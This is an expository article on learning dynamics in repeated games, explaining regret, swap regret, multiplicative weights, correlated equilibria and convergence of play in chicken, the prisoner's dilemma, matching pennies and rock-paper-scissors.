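# Learning dynamics in games and why measures of single agents can misrepresent the whole system

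## Games, learning rules and how their results are measured

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Learning in games is the part of game theory in which the same people, firms or programs meet in the same situation many times, and each adjusts its behaviour based on what has happened so far. Standard examples are commuters choosing between roads, advertisers bidding in online auctions, and shops whose software resets prices every day. The oldest results date from the 1950s, when James Hannan proved that players can, in the long run, do about as well as if they had always played the best single action, whatever their opponents do.

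Much of the theory evaluates one learner at a time by comparing what it earned with what it might have earned. This comparison tells us nearly everything about a single player whose payoff depends only on its own choices and the weather. With several learners, we also need to know their total payoff and whether their play settles down, and we can't infer either from good individual scores.

### Games and equilibria

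A game has players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) uses the game of chicken as an illustration, in which two drivers race towards a crossing from different streets and each can stop or go.

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Go** | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

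The first number in each cell is the payoff of the driver who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff of the driver who chooses the column.

A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to a player's actions, and its payoff is the expected payoff. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the others' strategies. In Chicken, the best response is Go against a driver who stops and Stop against a driver who goes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies that are all best responses to each other, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops. In the third, each driver stops with probability 5/6. Going then has an expected payoff of 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 5 = 0, the same as stopping, so neither driver can do better, and they crash with probability 1/36. John Nash proved that every game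 with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

In a single round of price-setting between sellers, the Nash equilibrium price is the competitive price, which is the benchmark for whether prices are too high.

### Repeated play and regret

In repeated play, the same game runs for $n$ rounds. A learning rule is a procedure that turns an agent's past observations into its next choice, or its next probabilities over choices. Under full feedback, the agent sees after each round the payoff that each of its actions would have given against the others' moves. Under bandit feedback (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"), it sees only the payoff of the action it took. For example, a seller with bandit feedback who charged 10 knows what it earned but has to guess what it would have earned at 9.

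Regret is the usual score for a learning rule. Write $a_t$ for the learner's action in round $t$, $b_t$ for the moves of everyone else, and $u(a,b)$ for the learner's payoff. Regret per round is

$$R_n=\max_{a'}\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[u(a',b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\bigr],$$

the average payoff the agent would have gained by playing its best single action throughout, with the others making the moves they actually made. Many writers call this external regret. A no-regret learner is a rule whose regret per round shrinks to zero (or below) as the rounds go by, whatever the others do.

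Swap regret is a stricter score. It allows corrections of the form "each time I played A, play B instead", with a separate replacement for each action if that helps:

$$S_n=\max_{f}\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[u(f(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\bigr],$$

where $f$ is any function from actions to actions. Ordinary regret is the special case in which $f$ sends everything to the same action, so swap regret can never be the smaller of the two.

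Four rounds are enough to show how they differ. Suppose a learner has actions A, B and C, its opponent alternates between L and R, and the learner plays A, B, A, B.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's move | L | R | L | R | |
| A would pay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B would pay | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C would pay | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Learner's payoff | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 6 |

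The best single action, C, would have earned 6, the same as the learner did, so the learner's regret is (6 − 6)/4 = 0. If the learner had played C each time it played A and kept B unchanged, its payoffs would have been 2, 2, 2, 2, so its swap regret is (8 − 6)/4 = 0.5. C also strictly dominates A, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A learner can therefore have zero regret while playing a strictly dominated action in half of all rounds.

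### Multiplicative weights

The obvious learning rule, follow-the-leader, plays whichever action has done best so far, but it can fail badly. Roth, in *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*, gives an example with two actions whose costs run (½, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and so on. Follow-the-leader picks the expensive action every time, for a total cost of $n-\tfrac12$, when either action alone would have cost about $n/2$. Every deterministic rule has this weakness, so the learner has to randomise. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that an opponent who can predict the learner's choice can always give that choice a payoff of 0 and the others a payoff of 1, which keeps regret at ½ or more.

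Multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights or Hedge, is the standard way to do it. The rule raises an action's probability exponentially in its past payoff. With payoffs between 0 and $h$, and $U_{t-1}(a)$ for what action $a$ would have earned in total before round $t$, the learner plays $a$ with probability

$$p_t(a)=\frac{(1+\eta)^{U_{t-1}(a)/h}}{\sum_{a'}(1+\eta)^{U_{t-1}(a')/h}}.$$

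The step size, or learning rate, $\eta$ sets how much each new payoff changes an action's weight. When $\eta=1$ and payoffs are 0 or 1, each payoff of 1 doubles the action's weight. If one action has received a payoff of 1 three times and the only other action has received it once, their weights are 8 and 2, and the learner picks the first with probability 0.8.

Given $k$ actions and a well-chosen step size, the expected regret per round is at most

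$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

Roth's proof takes a few lines and is worth seeing, because the trade-off in the step size falls straight out of it. Count costs between 0 and 1 instead of payoffs. Start every action with weight 1, and in each round multiply the weight of action $a$ by $1-\eta c_t(a)$, where $c_t(a)$ is its cost. Let $C$ be the learner's expected total cost and $C_a$ the total cost of action $a$. In each round the sum of the weights shrinks by a factor of exactly one minus $\eta$ times the learner's expected cost, so after $n$ rounds that sum is at most $k\,e^{-\eta C}$. On the other hand, the sum is at least the weight of any one action, which is at least $(1-\eta)^{C_a}$. Put the two together, take logarithms, and for $\eta\le\tfrac12$

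$$C-C_a\ \le\ \frac{\ln k}{\eta}+\eta\,C_a\ \le\ \frac{\ln k}{\eta}+\eta n .$$

Dividing by $n$ leaves $\ln k/(\eta n)$ plus $\eta$. The first term is large when the step size is small, because the learner keeps trying bad actions long after their payoffs have shown them to be bad. The second term grows with the step size and reflects the regret from switching actions too readily. Hartline compares two extreme cases. If one action always gives a payoff of 1 and the other always gives 0, a large step size is best. If the better action keeps alternating, a large step size makes the rule behave much like follow-the-leader, with the results described above. The two terms are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, which gives the bound. For ten actions, payoffs up to 1 and 10,000 rounds, that means a step size of about 0.015 and regret of at most 0.03 per round. After only 100 rounds, the corresponding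 guarantee is a weak 0.3 per round.

The best step size shrinks as $n$ grows. If the step size stays constant, the bound levels off near $\eta$ and never reaches zero.

Learning is slower with bandit feedback, but the learner can still estimate the payoffs it doesn't see. When it plays an action that it had probability $p$ of playing, it records the payoff divided by $p$, and it records 0 for every other action. These entries equal the true payoffs on average, since an action with probability 1/10 is played a tenth of the time and its payoff is then multiplied by ten. The learner must also try every action occasionally, or dividing by $p$ can produce extremely large estimates. Hartline quotes a bound of $2.63\,h\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$ for Exp3, a rule of this type. In the example with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.13, compared with 0.03 with full feedback.

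Anagnostides and colleagues note that multiplicative weights can have swap regret that does not shrink. Blum and Mansour fix this by running $k$ copies of the rule, one for each action. The copy for action A learns what would have been better in the rounds when the learner plays A. The learner then sets its probabilities so that its chance of playing A equals its chance of letting A's copy choose the action. This keeps swap regret per round below $2h\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$.

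### What low regret implies for the whole record of play

The discussion so far covers a single learner, and two relaxations of Nash equilibrium connect that learner to the group. Both are easiest to picture with a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution and privately tells each player its own action.

A distribution over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from any action recommended to them. In the game of chicken, a traffic light can produce such an equilibrium. Half the time it shows one driver Go and the other Stop, and half the time the reverse. A driver who sees Stop knows the other is going, and so prefers to stop. Each driver earns ½ on average and nobody crashes, an outcome that no pair of independent strategies can produce.

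In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the mediator's recommendation. This condition is weaker than correlated equilibrium because players might still want to disobey the recommendation once they hear it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Now let $z(a,b)$ be the share of rounds in which the learner played $a$ and the others played $b$. This is the record of play, stripped of its order. Sorting the rounds by what happened in them gives, for any alternative action $a'$,

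$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[u(a',b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\bigr]=\sum_{a,b}z(a,b)\bigl[u(a',b)-u(a,b)\bigr].$$

If the learner has no regret, the left side is at most zero for every $a'$. If $z$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium, the right side is at most zero for every $a'$ and every player. These are the same inequalities, so all players have zero regret exactly when their record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. For swap regret, keep only the rounds in which the learner played some particular action $j$:

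$$\sum_{b}z(j,b)\bigl[u(a',b)-u(j,b)\bigr]\le 0\quad\text{for all } j \text{ and } a'.$$

That is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. If regrets are at most $\varepsilon$, then by the same algebra no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

The proof is routine, but it was harder to establish whether simple learning rules lead players to correlated equilibria. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) showed that rules based on forecasts can. Suppose each player predicts the probabilities of the other's next move and plays a best response to that prediction. The predictions are calibrated if they match how often moves occur, so that, for example, a move forecast at 30% is played in about 30% of the rounds with that forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that when players best respond to calibrated forecasts, the record of play converges to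 the set of correlated equilibria. They also proved that a player can stay calibrated by randomising its forecasts, no matter how the other behaves.

Three years later, Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* introduced regret matching, a rule that needs no forecasts. A player who has just played $j$ calculates, for each other action, how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had played that action every time it played $j$. It switches to each action that would have raised its average payoff with probability proportional to the gain, and otherwise repeats $j$. If every player does this, the empirical distribution of their joint actions converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

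The record comes close to some correlated equilibrium, but a game may have a great many, good and bad. Foster and Vohra showed that in almost every game each of them is the limit of some pair of calibrated forecasting rules, so calibration alone does not select the good ones. The set of coarse correlated equilibria is larger still. Suppose the opponent in the four-round table above earns the same whatever happens. Then neither player has any regret, and the record (half A against L, half B against R) is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the learner plays a strictly dominated action half the time. Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that some coarse correlated equilibria contain only dominated actions. None of these results shows that the players reach a Nash equilibrium, which would require them to act independently even though they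 all share the same history.

### Totals and averages

Welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs. In chicken it is 1 under the traffic light, 0 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and −10 in a crash. The price of anarchy measures how much the group loses through self-interest. It is the ratio of total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. For games defined by payoffs, Xu and Zhao divide the highest possible welfare by welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium. Under both definitions, a value of 1 means no loss. For some classes of games, theorists have proved upper bounds on the ratio that also hold for no-regret learners whose play never settles.

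Claims about where learning leads also depend on whether they concern the time average, which is the average of all play so far, or the last iterate, which is the players' strategies in the current round. The theorems above concern the time average, which can converge even while the last iterate keeps changing forever.

Averaging each agent's behaviour separately can also misstate welfare. Suppose two drivers take turns, one going in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Neither has any regret or swap regret, and each earns ½ per round on average. Each driver stops half the time and goes half the time. Two drivers who did that independently would crash in a quarter of all rounds and earn an average of −1 each per round. Welfare computed from the separate averages is therefore −2 per round, when the true figure is 1. The averages describe each driver accurately but omit the correlation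 between their actions, which appears only in the joint record.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players can cooperate or defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player starts with 1, and a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only coarse correlated equilibrium. No-regret learners therefore end up defecting.

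If two agents always defect, each earns 1 a round. Either agent would have earned 0 by cooperating while the other still defected, so both have zero regret and zero swap regret. But together they earn 2 a round when they could have earned 4, so the price of anarchy is 2.

The other agents' moves, $b_t$, appear in both terms of the formula for regret. Regret therefore compares what happened with a world in which only the learner behaved differently and everyone else made the same moves, so it leaves out any effect of one agent's behaviour on another's.

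Ordinary regret leaves out how an opponent would react to different moves. This makes no difference against an agent that always defects, but against one that responds, it can make the better strategy look worse. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 each per round, the best joint result. Each has a regret of 1 per round, because defecting every time against the other's recorded moves would have earned 3. But a player who actually switched to constant defection would earn 3 once and then 1 in every later round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* to argue that ordinary regret is the wrong measure when opponents react.

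*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) studies an alternative called policy regret, which compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start, *including* the effect of the other players' reactions to that action. Suppose a learner cooperates in a share $c$ of the rounds against tit-for-tat. Each act of cooperation earns it 1 less than defecting would have against the same recorded moves, so its ordinary regret is $c$. Tit-for-tat also returns each act of cooperation one round later as a gift of 2, so apart from the first and last rounds the learner earns $1-c+2c=1+c$ on average. Constant cooperation would have earned 2, so its policy regret is $1-c$. The two scores add up to 1, so the learner can lower one only by raising the other. Arora and colleagues prove, with a different construction, that there are opponents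 against whom low regret on either measure forces high regret on the other.

Liu and colleagues compare the learner with strategies that react to the history of play. By that measure, a pair of tit-for-tat players has no regret in the long run. But this regret can shrink to zero only under limits on how the players' strategies use their memory of past play. A pair that always defects also has no regret, even though the outcome is bad, because defecting is the best reply to an unconditional defector.

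Policy regret also fails to reveal the shortfall when both players are ordinary learners. Arora and colleagues show that if both use no-regret rules that react only slightly to the latest few moves, as multiplicative weights does with a small step size, then low regret implies low policy regret. Two such learners in the prisoner's dilemma can have low regret by both measures while earning a combined 2 a round. Either would lose by cooperating alone, but adding their payoffs together shows that they earn 2 a round less than if both cooperated.

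## Matching pennies, where average play settles and actual play does not

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Matching pennies is the smallest interesting example. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher, who chooses the row below, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

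If a player favours one side, the opponent can exploit it, so in the only Nash equilibrium both players show heads with probability 1/2, and each earns 0 on average. If both players use multiplicative weights, their average play stays near this equilibrium while their actual play moves away from it.

### The update in log-odds

Let $p$ be the matcher's probability of playing heads and $q$ the opponent's. Heads earns the matcher $2q-1$ on average, and tails earns $1-2q$. Suppose for now that after every round each player sees the expected payoffs of its own two actions, as if it knew the other's probabilities.

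The algebra is simplest in log-odds, $a=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance of heads, and log-odds of 2 mean a chance of 88%. If each payoff $u$ multiplies an action's weight by $e^{\eta u}$, which differs from the earlier formula only in how it scales $\eta$, one round changes the log-odds to

$$a'=a+2\eta(2q-1),\qquad b'=b-2\eta(2p-1).$$

The matcher moves towards whatever the opponent favours, and the opponent moves away from whatever the matcher favours, so the pair $(a,b)$ circles around the equilibrium at $(0,0)$. Near the equilibrium, $2q-1$ is about $b/2$ and $2p-1$ is about $a/2$, so $a'\approx a+\eta b$ and $b'\approx b-\eta a$. Squaring and adding gives

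$$a'^2+b'^2\approx(1+\eta^2)(a^2+b^2).$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ each round. At $\eta=0.1$, it grows by about 0.5% per round and doubles in about 139 rounds. One trip around the equilibrium takes about 63 rounds.

A larger step size makes the spiral visible in a short run. This one has $\eta=0.5$ and starts from $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$.

| Round | $p$ | $q$ | Average $p$ so far | Average $q$ so far |
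|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.592 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 0.553 | 0.414 |
| 7 | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.497 | 0.409 |
| 9 | 0.301 | 0.610 | 0.453 | 0.443 |
| 11 | 0.444 | 0.759 | 0.443 | 0.495 |
| 13 | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.473 | 0.536 |
| 15 | 0.845 | 0.530 | 0.519 | 0.545 |

After one full circle, the matcher favors heads again, but with $p$ near 0.85 instead of 0.6. Both averages are within 0.05 of one half.

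### Why the averages settle

In matching pennies the update itself gives the answer. Adding up the changes in $b$ over $n$ rounds and rearranging gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n(2p_t-1)=\frac{b_1-b_{n+1}}{2\eta n}.$$

The average of $p$ approaches one half as long as $b$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds. $b$ can still become large under this condition, so play can become very lopsided while the average converges.

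A similar cancellation works in every two-player zero-sum game. Write $u$ for the first player's payoff, and $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for the two average strategies. When we add the players' regrets, the payoffs they actually received cancel, which leaves

$$R^{(1)}_n+R^{(2)}_n=\max_x u(x,\bar q)-\min_y u(\bar p,y).$$

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the average strategies, the total the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's averages. It is zero exactly when the averages form a Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) uses this identity to turn statements about regret into statements about how fast averages converge. In the table, the gap after 15 rounds is about 0.13.

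Averaging each driver's behaviour separately gave the wrong welfare in chicken. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, averaging each player's behaviour separately under any coarse correlated equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium.

With a constant step size, the standard guarantee is only that the averages come within order $\eta$ of equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a stronger result for gradient descent, a related rule in which probabilities respond linearly to past payoffs until they hit 0 or 1. In two-action zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, its total regret after $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt T$ for any fixed step size, so the averages converge exactly to equilibrium. Their proof tracks the players' accumulated payoffs, which spiral outwards. Each turn adds a roughly constant amount to the radius and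 takes time proportional to the radius, so $T$ rounds contain about $\sqrt T$ turns. They also show that, unless play starts at the equilibrium, both players mix in only finitely many rounds. After the last of these, at least one player always uses a pure strategy, even as the averages approach half and half.

### Circling in continuous time and drifting outwards in rounds

If we shrink the step size towards zero and speed up the rounds to match, play becomes a smooth curve, and the quantity

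$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

never changes. The matcher's gain from chasing exactly offsets the opponent's gain from running away. From the starting point in the table this quantity is 0.06, so both probabilities swing between 0.4 and 0.6 for ever.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a general version for "follow the regularized leader", a family of rules that choose the strategy with the highest total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. Multiplicative weights is the member whose penalty is based on entropy. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, a conserved quantity like the one above keeps differences in accumulated payoffs bounded. The dynamics also preserve volume, so a cloud of starting points, measured in those payoff differences, can change shape but cannot collapse to a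 point. Together with these two facts, a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 implies that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

These circling players have very low regret. In continuous time, each player's average regret after time $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t$, whatever the other player does. We therefore cannot use a regret score to distinguish a pair that has settled from a pair that never will. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also showed that when no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that appear in no equilibrium and then wander among the rest. Play is sure to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

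In discrete rounds, each update is a straight step along the tangent to one of these loops. Because the loops are convex, the step lands outside, which is where the factor $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ comes from. In the table, $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ falls from 0.060 to 0.033 by round 15. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this drift is general. They measured the players' distance from a fully mixed equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and showed that it never shrinks. Play moves towards the boundary, where some action has probability close to zero. The result also holds when the two players use different step sizes, for some decreasing step sizes, and for other rules from the same family.

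The outward drift also makes play hard to predict. If strategies are plotted in log-odds, one round of matching pennies multiplies the area of a small patch of starting points by $1+16\eta^2p(1-p)q(1-q)$. Near the equilibrium at $\eta=0.1$, the area grows by 1% a round. In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) use this kind of expansion to show that multiplicative weights is chaotic in zero-sum games, so even a computer's rounding errors eventually change the path. They also prove that some starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium lead to rounds in which both players put nearly all their probability on a single action. An action whose probability has fallen to $\delta$ then takes on the order of $\frac1\eta\ln\frac1\delta$ rounds to recover.

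### When players see only the coins

Real players see only the coin their opponent showed, not the probability behind it. The matcher's log-odds then move by exactly $2\eta$ each round, up after heads and down after tails. This matters most at the equilibrium. Players who start at exactly half and half stay there for ever if they learn from expected payoffs, but with real coins they leave at once, and the expected value of $a^2+b^2$ at first grows by about $8\eta^2$ a round. At $\eta=0.1$, log-odds of about 1 in either direction are typical after 25 rounds, which means a 73% or 27% chance of heads.

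Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, studied the long-run behavior of this random process with fixed step sizes and full feedback. In a game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the share of rounds that players spend in any region away from the boundary falls to zero. Two players using multiplicative weights end up spending almost all their time on nearly pure strategies, though their average strategies still approach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

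Changing the learning rule within the usual families doesn't remove the oscillation. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, studied two-player, two-action games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. They considered any rule with these properties:

- Its total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt t$ against every opponent, which is the best possible order.
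- It depends on the past only through how often the opponent has played each action.
- In any given round, it responds to that frequency in one consistent direction.

If both players use such rules, their mixed strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability one.

The argument is easiest to see when the opponent has settled on flipping a fair coin every round. After $t$ flips, heads and tails typically differ by about $\sqrt t$. Multiplicative weights with a step size of $1/\sqrt t$ turns that difference into log-odds of about 2, however large $t$ is. Even after a million rounds, there is roughly a one in three chance that the matcher's probability of heads is above 88% or below 12%. A rule that ignored differences of this size would avoid these swings, but it would also miss the gains available when an opponent really did favour heads by that much. Achieving the best worst-case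 regret therefore means giving up stable play.

### Optimistic updates

If players do see each other's expected payoffs, a small change to multiplicative weights makes their actual strategies converge. The optimistic version replaces the latest payoff $u_t$ with $2u_t-u_{t-1}$, which is the latest payoff plus its most recent change. For the matcher the update becomes

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+2\eta\bigl[2(2q_t-1)-(2q_{t-1}-1)\bigr],$$

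and the opponent's changes in the same way.

The extrapolated payoff is a forecast of the next round's payoff. A step along the tangent at the current point moves play outwards, but a step in the direction of the tangent at the *next* point would divide the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. Extrapolation comes close to this. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, for small step sizes, the distance eventually shrinks each round by a factor of

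$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}}\approx1-\frac{\eta^2}{2}.$$

At $\eta=0.1$, the optimistic rule halves the distance from equilibrium about every 137 rounds, while the ordinary rule doubles it in 139. With the table's starting point and step size, optimistic players reach $p=0.493$ and $q=0.505$ by round 15.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) extends this result, for a small constant step size, to smooth payoff functions that are convex in one player's strategy and concave in the other's.

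Convergence can still be extremely slow. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains why for games whose unique equilibrium uses every action. Each round reduces the divergence from equilibrium by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$ times the variance of the payoffs across each player's actions, weighted by the probabilities in use. When a player puts 99.9% of the probability on one action, this variance is tiny even if the action is a poor choice, so the player moves away from it slowly. If $\delta$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the time needed can grow exponentially in $1/\delta$, and the paper proves that this is unavoidable for the rule. The quantity $e^{1/\delta}$ is about 7 when $\delta=1/2$ and about 22,000 when $\delta=0.1$.

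Their proof also requires a step size of at most 1/468 in matching pennies. At that step size, the distance would take about 300,000 rounds to halve. The condition is probably far stricter than necessary, since their simulation converges at a step size of 0.2 in a game with a half-and-half equilibrium.

Whether play has come close to equilibrium also depends on the measure. One measure is the duality gap, which reflects how exploitable the strategies are. For two-action games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that when optimistic players start from even probabilities, this gap is of order $T^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor, in at least one of the first $T$ rounds. Yet for every $T$ there is a game in which the strategies stay at least 1/3 away from equilibrium throughout those rounds in total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability.

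Cheung and Piliouras found that optimistic and ordinary multiplicative weights swap behavior in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff. The optimistic rule expands volume and is chaotic, while the ordinary rule contracts volume.

### How fast actual play can converge

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the slow cases with a different construction. Each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights privately and plays the running average of the strategies the algorithm produces. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, a player can recover the payoffs against the opponent's private strategy by multiplying this round's payoffs by $t$ and subtracting $t-1$ times last round's. The private algorithms update on these recovered payoffs, so they learn as if they were playing each other directly.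 With $d$ actions per player, the duality gap of the strategies played in round $t$ is of order $(\log d)/t$.

In zero-sum games, the total regret of optimistic multiplicative weights stays below a limit that depends on the number of actions but not on the number of rounds, $T$. Ordinary multiplicative weights cannot match this bound in general. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites a two-action example by Chen and Peng in which the ordinary version's total regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. Tsuchiya proved that, when both players have the same number of actions, no deterministic pair of learning rules can improve on the optimistic version's convergence rate for average play by more than a constant factor.

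These rates assume full feedback. If each player sees only a noisy payoff for its own action, the average and the last iterate converge at different rates. The best rates for the duality gap, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| What each player sees | Average play | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of every action | $t^{-1}$ | $t^{-1}$ |
| Payoff of its own action only | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability |
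| Payoff of its own action, and the opponent's action | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/2}$ |

If we ignore constants, the gap takes about 10,000 rounds to shrink to 0.01 at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, a million at $t^{-1/3}$ and 100 million at $t^{-1/4}$.

*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proved the lower bounds for players who see only their own payoffs, using games close to matching pennies. In these games, an unknown number $\varepsilon$ determines the first player's best mixture, while the second player's equilibrium strategy is always half and half. When the second player uses that strategy, the first player's two actions have the same expected payoff, so the first player learns nothing about $\varepsilon$. If the second player deviates by $\delta$, the payoffs contain a signal of size about $\delta\varepsilon$, which the first player can distinguish from noise over $T$ rounds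 only once $T\delta^2\varepsilon^2$ reaches about 1.

With a large constant $\delta$, the players could detect an $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/2}$. But convergence of the last iterate requires $\delta$ to shrink too, and as each player nears its equilibrium strategy, it reveals less of the information the other needs to find its own. If $\delta$ can be no larger than about $\varepsilon$, the condition becomes $T\varepsilon^4\approx1$, which gives $T^{-1/4}$. If the guarantee only has to hold in expectation, the players can instead deviate widely in a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds. This adds about $\varepsilon$ to the error on average, and the condition becomes $T\varepsilon^3\approx1$, which gives $T^{-1/3}$.

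The first methods to reach these rates had drawbacks, such as needing a shared random draw or a number of rounds fixed in advance. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) achieves the $t^{-1/4}$ rate without them. Its rule adds a penalty that becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero, which keeps the estimated payoffs under control. The step size shrinks as $t^{-3/4}$, much faster than the $t^{-1/2}$ behind the usual regret guarantee, so the rule responds only weakly to the random differences that keep ordinary no-regret players moving. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) obtains the same rate for games in which actions also change the state of play, provided that the expected time to reach every state is bounded.

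Seeing the opponent's actions removes the obstacle because players can then estimate each entry of the payoff table, even when the opponent is playing its equilibrium strategy. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) achieves a convergence rate of $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability. Its algorithm estimates the table and solves a penalised version of the game only about $\log t$ times in $t$ rounds. The paper notes that players can often see this information; companies, for example, can see their competitors' prices. In matching pennies with known rules, a player's own coin and payoff reveal the other coin, so the slow rates apply only when the payoffs are unknown or noisy.

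### Instability without lost welfare

Welfare in matching pennies is zero in every round, whether play settles, circles or ends up at the boundary. Instability can lower welfare in other games, as in the two-road example, but here it can only move money from one player to the other.

The average conceals how predictable a player is. Over the 15 rounds in the table, the matcher's average probability of heads is 0.519. An opponent who knew only this average could have won about 0.04 a round by always showing tails, while one who knew the matcher's actual probability in each round could have won about 0.29.

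## Rock-paper-scissors with costly ties, where endless cycling pays better than equilibrium

In matching pennies, the players' payoffs add up to zero however they play. In rock-paper-scissors with costly ties, an example from Hartline, the players' total payoff is higher if play doesn't settle. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, as usual, but both players lose 6 if they tie.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
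|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | −6, −6 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | −6, −6 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −6, −6 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Each player wins, loses and ties equally often, so each earns (1 − 1 − 6)/3 = −2 per round on average.

### A cycle with no ties

Suppose instead that the players take turns, and each switches on its turn to the best response to the other's current action.

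| Step | Row player | Column player | Payoffs | Next switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | 1, −1 | Column to paper |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | −1, 1 | Row to scissors |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1, −1 | Column to rock |
| 4 | Scissors | Rock | −1, 1 | Row to paper |
| 5 | Paper | Rock | 1, −1 | Column to scissors |
| 6 | Paper | Scissors | −1, 1 | Row to rock |

After step 6 the cycle starts again. The players never tie, and each earns 0 on average. Yet each player chooses each action in two of the six steps, the same frequency as in the Nash equilibrium. Someone who recorded only these frequencies would conclude that the players had reached equilibrium and were each losing 2 a round.

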